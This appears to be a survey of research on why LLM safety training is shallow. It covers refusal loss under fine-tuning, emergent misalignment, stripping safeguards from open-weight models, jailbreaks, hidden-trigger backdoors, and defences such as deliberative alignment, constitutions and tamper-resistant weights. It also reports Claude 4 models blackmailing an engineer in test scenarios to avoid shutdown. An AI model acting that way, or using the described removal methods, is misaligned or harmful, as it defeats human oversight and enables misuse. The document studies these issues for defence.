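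Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings. If every safe answer opens with the same token, *R* is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If safe answers also have ten equally likely openings, *R* is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, and the pull away from safety is about one-eleventh as strong.

Huang and colleagues tested this by aligning models on four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. The effects of narrower safety training faded faster, even when the second round of training used general instructions unrelated to safety. Stock apologies closely resemble the narrow case. Narrow training is a more encouraging cause of fragility than dataset size, because developers can vary their examples but cannot easily match trillions of tokens. However, the models had only 2 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers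 tested the theory's qualitative predictions without measuring the forces directly.

### Harmless training data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the 2023 paper that drew attention to harmless fine-tuning, suggested that models might forget their safety training, but it did not test the idea. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using five harmless datasets. Three datasets contained general instructions and answers, one school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and one medical exam questions.

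In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of these versions had been trained on general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after training on instructions, but with no more than 1.4% after training on mathematics or medicine. When asked how to rob a bank, the version trained on one of the sets of instructions began planning the robbery, while the version trained on mathematics still refused.

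Dataset size doesn't easily explain this, because every dataset supplied the same 1,600 examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples and proposes that the ones furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to make it revert. That may well be right, but then the content of the data matters at least as much as the amount. Instruction datasets probably do more damage because they give a model practice at immediately answering whatever it is asked.

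Cao and colleagues also did not find that refusals weakened more in larger models. After the weakening, Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B with 13% to 22%. This result and that of Ji and colleagues may both be correct, because Cao and colleagues used harmless training data and Ji and colleagues did not.

A customer could not safely assume that training on mathematics is harmless, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Cao and colleagues found unaffected. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found one model, OLMo-2-13B, that lost refusals after training on mathematics. In their experiments, changing only the random seed typically shifted compliance by 5 points, and once by 26.

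To test for forgetting, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before on all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank at the last token of the formatting after the request, just before the answer begins. Versions with weakened refusals typically kept 38% of the original gap there, and the others kept 87%.

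These are the two places where Zhao and colleagues had found separate signals for harm and refusal. The fine-tuned models evidently still encoded which requests were harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns safety-relevant information into a refusal. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so these results show where the change occurs but don't fully explain it. They also matter for monitoring, because the classifier, with its original threshold, typically missed 39% of harmful requests at the later position in the weakened models but at most 3% at the earlier one.

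It remains odd that unrelated training reaches the safety mechanism at all. A model has billions of weights, and if only a few directions of change among them affect safety, an update for some other purpose should almost always be nearly perpendicular to those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept this for the first steps of fine-tuning but argue that it does not last. As training proceeds, the direction of the updates changes, and the curvature of the training objective can bend the path towards the sensitive directions. Under their conditions, the drift along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time *t*, and the damage grows as the square of the drift, so

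damage ∝ *λγ*²*t*⁴,

where *λ* measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions and *γ* how strongly the new task bends the path towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove that degradation is unavoidable when these conditions hold. For simplicity, they assume that the starting model already performs perfectly on each aspect of alignment, though they state that weaker conditions would do. Whether the conditions hold for a given model and task has to be tested, and 54 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues made largely kept their refusals. The timing of the damage doesn't fit the predicted growth with the fourth power of time very well either. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. Under the fourth-power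 law, only 1/4,096 of the rise would have come that early. This does not refute the law, which covers only early training and describes probabilities, not compliance. But it is hard to see how a developer could use it to predict when refusals will fail.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that were bad in one narrow way, such as computer code with security flaws, and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated tasks.

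*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on data about risky financial decisions. Before this training, none of the model's answers to the test questions counted as misaligned. Afterwards 40.7% did, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Huang and colleagues also induced broad misalignment in smaller models from three families, so the effect does not depend on one developer's training.

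One explanation is that the narrow examples strengthen internal features that represent a type of character. A model may learn to give reckless financial advice by becoming more like a reckless or malicious adviser in general. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) presents this explanation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to teach a model the narrow task without the broad effects. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is some evidence that gradient-based training produces the broad change more readily than a narrow one, although other schedules or methods might succeed. The shifts in the model's internal activity on the training prompts also overlapped considerably with those on the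 unrelated test questions, which helps explain why the bad behaviour spreads.

The original model's representations seem to survive here as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found a direction for honesty in the model before its financial training, then steered the misaligned version along it. Depending on the method, misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%, and honesty rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above its starting level. The honesty direction still worked after that training, much as the harm signal stayed readable in Cao and colleagues' models.

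Repairs may be less complete than they look. Huang and colleagues removed most of the misaligned behaviour with only a few steps of ordinary training, then brought it all back with a few steps of bad training. A model that passes every behavioural test after such a repair can therefore be much closer to misbehaving than one that was never misaligned.

The damage from narrow training varies a good deal from one question to another, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the alignment of individual answers from the model's activity on the same questions before that training. But this helps only a developer who already suspects a problem and has chosen the right questions. A provider that screened a customer's financial examples for requests about weapons or crime would find nothing, and would have little reason to test the resulting model on anything except finance. This is probably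 the best evidence for critics who complain that nobody can say what alignment training changes.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Deliberate attempts can remove refusals far more thoroughly than later training does by accident. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much more dangerous open-weight models become without their safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards by known methods.

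Nobody has published a set of realistic weapons questions with expert answers, and doing so would itself be dangerous. The researchers therefore multiplied how often a model complied with open-ended dangerous requests by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. They call the product the model's effective dangerous capability, and its increase after removal the safety gap.

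In biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Stripping barely changed accuracy, which supports the critics' premise that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. If stripping raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both of these models, the gap, which is the rise in compliance times accuracy, would be about 0.50 for the smallest (0.90 × 0.55) and 0.77 for the largest (0.90 × 0.85). The measured gap widened with scale in both model families.

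With their safeguards on, the models' effective dangerous capability stayed low at nearly every size. A developer who tested only the release version would therefore see almost no increase in danger from a small model to a very large one. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test the following month, using worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

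Removing refusals took relatively little computing power at every model size tested. One approach, which fine-tuned the models on a few dozen examples, made their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Another approach, which involved no training, left the quality of answers about the same. Defenders therefore cannot count on the removal of refusals to make a model's other answers worse.

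The multiplication is a rough proxy for danger, because a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may be much worse at guiding someone through a real project. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could overstate the danger for this reason. They tested only models with ordinary safety training, without safeguards meant to resist modification.

### What the number of modified models means

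In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face tagged as having their safeguards removed (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 2026). NPR reported over 6,000 in May, but that figure covered only one removal method, so comparing the two doesn't reliably measure growth.

Some of the models in circulation are capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with modified versions on Hugging Face. The model wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

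A count of tags is still weak evidence about harm. Uploaders choose the tags, and one person may publish several versions of the same model. The count doesn't measure how many people download each model or what they do with it, and a small, outdated model counts as much as a powerful one, so the total could overstate the danger from the models it includes. It also omits modified models that people keep private, so it could understate how many exist.

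A model's purpose is just as hard to infer. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and in October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. But Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed for attacks. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same reporting, relays Weidmann's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. In the same article, the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that security professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities, but considers free distribution an obvious risk.

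To estimate the harm, someone would need to know how often people used these models in actual attacks and how many of those attacks would have failed without them. Some attackers could have removed the safeguards themselves, tricked a hosted model, or managed without a model.

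## Training for reasons and character instead of bare refusal

A common reply to the critics is that removing a model's refusals removes only a superficial habit. On this view, good behaviour would be harder to remove if training had taught the model why some requests are dangerous or given it a stable character. Developers have moved towards this kind of training since 2024, and researchers have proposed several ways to make refusal less superficial.

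Researchers need to test separately whether a model behaves safely on unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks, whether it stays safe after a customer fine-tunes it for ordinary work, and whether it stays safe after someone deliberately tampers with it. A model might pass one of these tests and fail the next. Most of the published results are about prompts.

### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues, who measured how few tokens safety training affects, tried two remedies. One adds unusual training examples, in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. If *x* is the request and *r* the refusal, ordinary safety training raises *p*(*r* | *x*), the probability of refusing given the request. The added examples also raise

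*p*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁ … *h*ₖ),

the probability of refusing after *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*. Qi and colleagues set *k* to 0 half the time and otherwise picked it at random between 1 and 100. They used only 256 harmful requests, and mixed in harmless ones with the model's usual answers so that its general behaviour would not drift.

When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B's chat version continued it harmfully 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% of the time afterwards. The protection was much weaker when the training examples contained at most 5 harmful tokens, with the rate at 40 tokens still 41.8%. The method also helped less against a jailbreak that recasts requests as programming tasks, reducing its success rate from 82.5% to 53.5%.

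The other remedy changes how later fine-tuning works. If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, then limiting how far training can move those tokens should preserve it. Ordinary training pushes up the probability of every token in its examples. Qi and colleagues multiplied that push by

*w* = 2 / (1 + (*p*new / *p*old)^*β*),

where *p*old is the probability that the original aligned model gave the token, *p*new is its current probability, and *β* sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal and *w* is 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, *w* is about 0.02 if *β* is 2, so the push has almost stopped. If *β* is 0.1, *w* is still 0.89. The researchers set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

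The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that Llama-2-7B answered after various kinds of further training. The hidden-trigger figures are for requests that contained the trigger.

| Data used in further training | Original model, ordinary training | Recovery-trained model, ordinary training | Original model, constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
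| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers after a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |

Recovery examples worked well against harmless data but rather badly against harmful data. The constraint worked well against both, partly because Qi and colleagues also began the constrained training with smaller steps. On dialogue summaries, ordinary training with the same smaller initial steps gave a rate of 3.8%, while the constraint without them gave 23.1%, hardly better than ordinary training without them. On the harmful answers, the constraint clearly mattered, since smaller initial steps alone left the rate at 89.4%.

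The constraint also reduced accuracy on the mathematics task, from 41.7% after ordinary training to 37.4% after constrained training. A strict limit at every position reduced it to 2.1%. Peter Henderson, one of the researchers, called the trade-off "a careful balancing act" in O'Regan's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (2025).

The constraint works only if the person doing the training uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose it on customers because the company runs the training, but someone with a copy of the weights will leave it out. The relevant figures for an open-weight model are therefore those for the recovery-trained model, which still answered more than half of the harmful requests after each kind of hostile training.

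### Practising without the refusal signal

Recovery examples prepare a model for a bad opening. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tried to prepare it for the loss of the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that Arditi and colleagues found to control refusal. Their method, DeepRefusal, uses recovery examples and also suppresses activity along that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. Because the model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, it has to learn to refuse by some other route. Training one model took about 45 minutes on a single chip.

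When Xie and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in the original Llama-3-8B chat model, it complied with 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2% after DeepRefusal training. The success rate of a jailbreak that uses programming tasks fell from 87.1% to 0.2%, although the training data contained no examples of it. They report that attack success fell by about 95% across models and attacks, but with some large exceptions. After training, Llama-2-7B still complied with 36.9% of harmful requests when they suppressed the direction, and Mistral-7B complied with 73.5% of harmful requests recast as programming tasks.

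Their comparisons between ingredients are more informative than the average. A Llama-3 model trained on recovery examples alone still complied with 77.7% of requests once the researchers suppressed the refusal direction. One trained only to cope with that suppression continued 83.7% of answers that started harmfully. Each ingredient mainly fixed the weakness it simulated, as one would expect of a patch. A model that had learned why the requests were harmful should have coped with both. However, training against suppression alone also cut the success rate of the jailbreak with programming tasks to 5.2%, which is evidence that the training did more than patch one weakness.

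More suppression during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It refused 20.0% of them after training on recovery examples alone, 28.5% at the researchers' chosen setting, and 49.5% at the most extreme setting.

DeepRefusal was tested against one kind of deliberate tampering, the suppression of internal activity, and largely withstood it in two of three models. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from their study, but anyone who can alter a model's internal activity can normally fine-tune it too, and would use whichever method worked.

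### Giving the reasons

Refusal may also be superficial because the example answers used in training tend to start with the same apology, and a model can learn to produce that apology whenever a prompt contains an alarming word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the explanation that follows it. They then trained base models on the statement, the explanation, or both, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions.

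After training on both refusals and explanations, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but not for blowing up a house. Across two sets of harmless requests with alarming wording, it answered 71% and 60%, up from 39% and 41%. The loss of safety was small. Compliance with openly harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another. Explanations that named the particular danger worked better than generic ones, raising the rates of answering harmless requests to 80% and 72%.

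The apology seems to be only part of the problem, since any fixed opening apparently encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests.

Explanations did not make the model noticeably harder to jailbreak. Average compliance across four sets of adversarial prompts was 20% with explanations alone and 21% with both parts. Explanations might make refusals last longer under later training. Huang and colleagues found that the effects of uniform safety training fade fastest, and answers without a stock opening are less uniform. But this is a guess, because Kim and Kim's main experiments involved only prompts.

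In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches o1 and o3 the text of its written policy and trains them to reason about it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts this with older methods, which used written rules only to grade answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the grades. In one example, a user sent o1 an encoded request for payment methods that the police could not trace. The model decoded it, noticed the trick, went through the relevant policy and refused. OpenAI reports that, again in tests on prompts, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations.

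Training a model to reason about safety does not necessarily replace its earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used deliberative alignment to train six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on examples written by other models that could already reason this way. The six models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. Their token probabilities were closer to those of the original model when they answered unsafely than when they answered safely.

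The students were also inconsistent. For a good share of the requests that drew an unsafe answer, most of the eight attempts were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang exploited this by picking the attempt whose internal activity least resembled the original model's, which cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. The method still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, so that round had not removed the old behaviour either. The students are small models trained to copy others, and o3 may well be different. But the result is consistent with the view that safety training is added to a model whose earlier tendencies survive.

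### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI's next step was to stop treating refusal as the goal. With safe completions, the method it used for GPT-5, a model can answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. Yuan and colleagues set the reward for each answer to

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal 0.1 and 1, and a harmless overview 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. The older approach gave no credit for anything between compliance and refusal.

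Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On openly malicious requests about crime, an automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the safe-completion model, though the researchers think these failures were probably less severe.

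The mistakes seem to become milder. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to safe completions. Yuan and colleagues tested only prompts in their main experiments.

### A constitution and a character

Anthropic goes further and tries to train a character. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is central to their training. An earlier version relied on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the new version mostly gives reasons for behaving in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic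 acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

The case for giving reasons is that nobody can write a training example for every situation. The best published evidence for it is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that, in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios. Across three such tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

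Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better still, even though the model never faces the dilemma itself. Misbehaviour fell to about 1% with 3 million tokens of these conversations, whereas examples resembling the test took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to pass the test.

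Giving reasons may not be exactly what made the difference. When preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, even though the original answers had been written with instructions to follow the constitution. The quality of the answers evidently matters a great deal, and its effect is hard to separate from that of giving reasons.

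Before teaching models to chat, Anthropic also trained them on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. These texts resemble pretraining data more than they resemble conversations. The researchers hypothesize that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

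Ji and colleagues argue that alignment is fragile because its dataset is so much smaller than the one used for pretraining. Putting alignment material into pretraining probably would not do much to correct that imbalance. One set of Anthropic's stories came to about 30 million tokens, whereas even TinyLlama was trained on up to 3 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. If such stories make alignment last, it will probably be because of what they teach about AI characters. Anthropic added them after the main pretraining, so its experiments do not settle what would happen if a developer mixed them in from the start.

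Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement survived more training. They put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, and those trained on the constitution still did better than the others afterwards. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result is little evidence that the improvement would survive a customer's fine-tuning and no evidence that it would survive an attacker's.

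OpenAI's reasoning has moved closer to Anthropic's. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that the company is exploring training methods to help models absorb the principles, and that current models do not yet fully reflect them. There is therefore little evidence to assess yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have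 obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

### Can a disposition resist retraining?

Well-founded behaviour plausibly lasts longer, because a model that refuses for many connected reasons has more to unlearn than one that has memorised an apology. The recovery-trained Llama-2 was at least safer than the original after every kind of further training Qi and colleagues tried. When that training used ordinary data, the improvement was large enough to matter to a company that sells fine-tuning.

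The objection is that a disposition is stored in the weights, so further training can change it. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the supplied answers more likely, whatever the model would have said. For a token with probability *p*, the direct push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. So a firm disposition against an answer does not weaken the training signal and, if anything, strengthens it. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six steps of training on harmful answers raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

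A firmer disposition may still take more training steps or more data to undo. It can raise *T*, the resources needed for tampering, but it can't make *T* infinite.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. It rewards answers the model wrote itself, so a model that never writes a harmful answer is never rewarded for one, and its disposition would protect it. But an attacker who holds the weights can choose a different method and supply harmful answers for the model to train on.

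Training a character might even create a weakness. Anthropic's results are impressive because training on a little advice about dilemmas improved behaviour in quite different situations. Emergent misalignment looks like the reverse, since narrow examples of bad conduct worsen behaviour on unrelated subjects. If a model's good conduct on weapons, fraud and privacy all depends on one character, then training that shifts the character could damage all three. A collection of separate habits would be clumsier but might be less vulnerable to this. This is speculative, and *Teaching Claude Why* reports no direct test of it. Such a test would fine-tune a constitution-trained model and a refusal-trained one on the same harmful data and compare how long each kept behaving well.

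The reply to the critics is well supported for prompts and has some support for ordinary fine-tuning. For deliberate fine-tuning, only Qi and colleagues give figures for any of these methods. Their results, from models with about 7 billion weights, support the critics. Prateek Mittal, another of the researchers, told O'Regan that deeper alignment was necessary for a robust defence but not sufficient.

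### Keeping the model correctable

It is also unclear whether developers should want a model that resists all retraining, because such a model would keep any mistakes from its earlier training. Anthropic could reduce blackmail in its Claude models because further training still changed them. OpenAI decided that its refusal policy had been too crude and trained later models differently.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to accept correction. According to Anthropic's announcement, when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. OpenAI's revised Spec adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or shut down a model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*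 (2026).

A model can try to follow such a principle while it is running. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, a retrained model decided not to resist its own deletion, partly because the company's leadership had approved it. But a model cannot exercise this judgment during fine-tuning, because it has no opportunity to check who is training it. An update to the weights has the same effect whether the developer or a thief computes it, so weights alone cannot make values hold against strangers but yield to the developer during training.

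Developers can partly avoid this conflict by keeping an unprotected copy, making corrections there, and adding the protection again before each release. This lets them keep correcting the model, but it doesn't help a hospital that has downloaded the model and wants to fix a fault in it. Training weights specifically to resist modification creates the same conflict. The conflict is much less serious for a hosted model, because the provider decides who can train it and can leave the weights easy to change.

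## Training weights to resist modification

Ordinary safety training prepares a model for the requests it will receive but does not account for later tampering with its weights. Researchers have tried to address this by including tampering in the training. Henderson and colleagues built an early version in 2022 and tested whether it could impede fine-tuning a language model to extract demographic information. Later methods aim to protect chatbots. Their inventors have often reported striking results, but outside testers have mostly failed to reproduce them.

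### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model that already has some safeguard, such as ordinary refusal training. TAR has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. The outer loop checks how the attacked copy behaves and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will behave better. When the safeguard was refusal, the outer loop ran 100 times.

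Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × E[ *L*resist(attack(*θ*)) ] + *λ*₂ × *L*retain(*θ*).

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over those attacks. *L*resist is low when the attacked copy still behaves safely. For refusal, it falls as the copy's probability of refusing rises relative to its probability of giving a harmful answer. *L*retain, which preserves usefulness, is the model's error in predicting ordinary text plus the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and its activity before TAR began. The multipliers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

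Suppose one candidate set of weights has a resistance loss of 2.0 and a retain loss of 0.5, and a second has losses of 0.8 and 0.9. If both multipliers are 1, the totals are 2.5 and 1.7, so training favours the second candidate, which is more resistant. If *λ*₁, the multiplier on the resistance loss, is reduced to 0.1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.98, so training favours the first, which is more useful.

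TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, works out the correction that would improve the attacked copy, and applies it to the original. This ignores how changing the original weights also changes the path of the attack. An exact calculation would account for this by tracing how each original weight affects the outcome through all 64 steps, but that takes too much computation.

The choice of *L*resist matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to suppress dangerous knowledge, at first by rewarding the model for increasing the attacker's error. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about dangerous text worked better, and the defense eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

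TAR improved refusal only modestly. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR version of Llama-3-8B 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. It was much better at limiting dangerous knowledge. After attacks, the TAR model correctly answered 35.2% of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. But TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and it protected poorly against some forms of fine-tuning that use less compute by training only a small number of added weights.

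### Making harmful training backfire

TAR is meant to keep a model safe after an attack, whereas a self-destructing model is meant to become useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) arranges the weights so that learning from harmful data damages the model's general ability.

Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. Training reduces the error on some data by moving the weights against that data's gradient. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient for harmful data and *g*ᵦ the gradient for ordinary data. SEAM minimises

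*L*unlearn + *α* × *L*refuse + *β* × cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ).

The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and minimising it pushes them to point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, *g*ₐ is (1, 0) and *g*ᵦ is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of −0.8. A harmful training step of size 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the error on harmful data by 0.1 but raises the error on ordinary data by 0.08.

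A short attack might do too little damage this way. *L*unlearn therefore makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so the attacker has to train it for longer and does more damage. *L*refuse trains the model to decline harmful requests, which also keeps it stable. Without this term, the model's general performance fell close to guessing before any attack.

On Llama-2-7B, SEAM barely affected normal use. Average accuracy on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Under the most intense attack, accuracy fell below 30%. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while accuracy stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

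SEAM did less well in other tests. When attackers used kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training, the gentlest version of the attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and accuracy at 49.7%, which meets both conditions for a successful attack. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset, accuracy stayed at 50.8% and harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the threshold for success. Harmfulness reached 76.6% in an undefended model, so SEAM clearly helped, but it did not make the model's accuracy collapse as intended.

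The threat of destruction is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because an attacker who ruins one copy of a downloaded model can try again with the original file. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to their defence and report that it withstood them. They leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to teach the model one harmful task while preserving its general ability, and whether it works on very large models.

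### Slowing harmful training down

A developer can also make a model's weights harder to train without changing its answers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SpecDef, and proves that a knowledgeable attacker can defeat it.

Training resembles walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so the steps have to be small. In a model with two weights, *x* and *y*, and an error of ½(100*x*² + *y*²), the steep *x* direction limits the step size to 0.02. Each step can then shrink *y* by at most 2%, so halving *y* takes about 34 steps. If the 100 becomes 10,000, the limit falls to 0.0002 and halving *y* takes about 3,500 steps, even though the *y* term is unchanged.

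More sophisticated training methods suffer less but do not escape. For the fastest methods that rely only on gradients, under idealised conditions, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy is about

√(2*Ld*² / *ε*) − 1,

where *L* is the sharpest curvature, *d* the distance to the solution and *ε* the acceptable error. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold therefore multiplies the steps by about 100.

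SpecDef raises the curvature by greatly enlarging certain components of the weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. For example, if a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 1 and 1 give the same output as 1,000 and 0.001. But adding 0.001 to the second weight changes the output by 0.1% with the first pair and doubles it with the second pair. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

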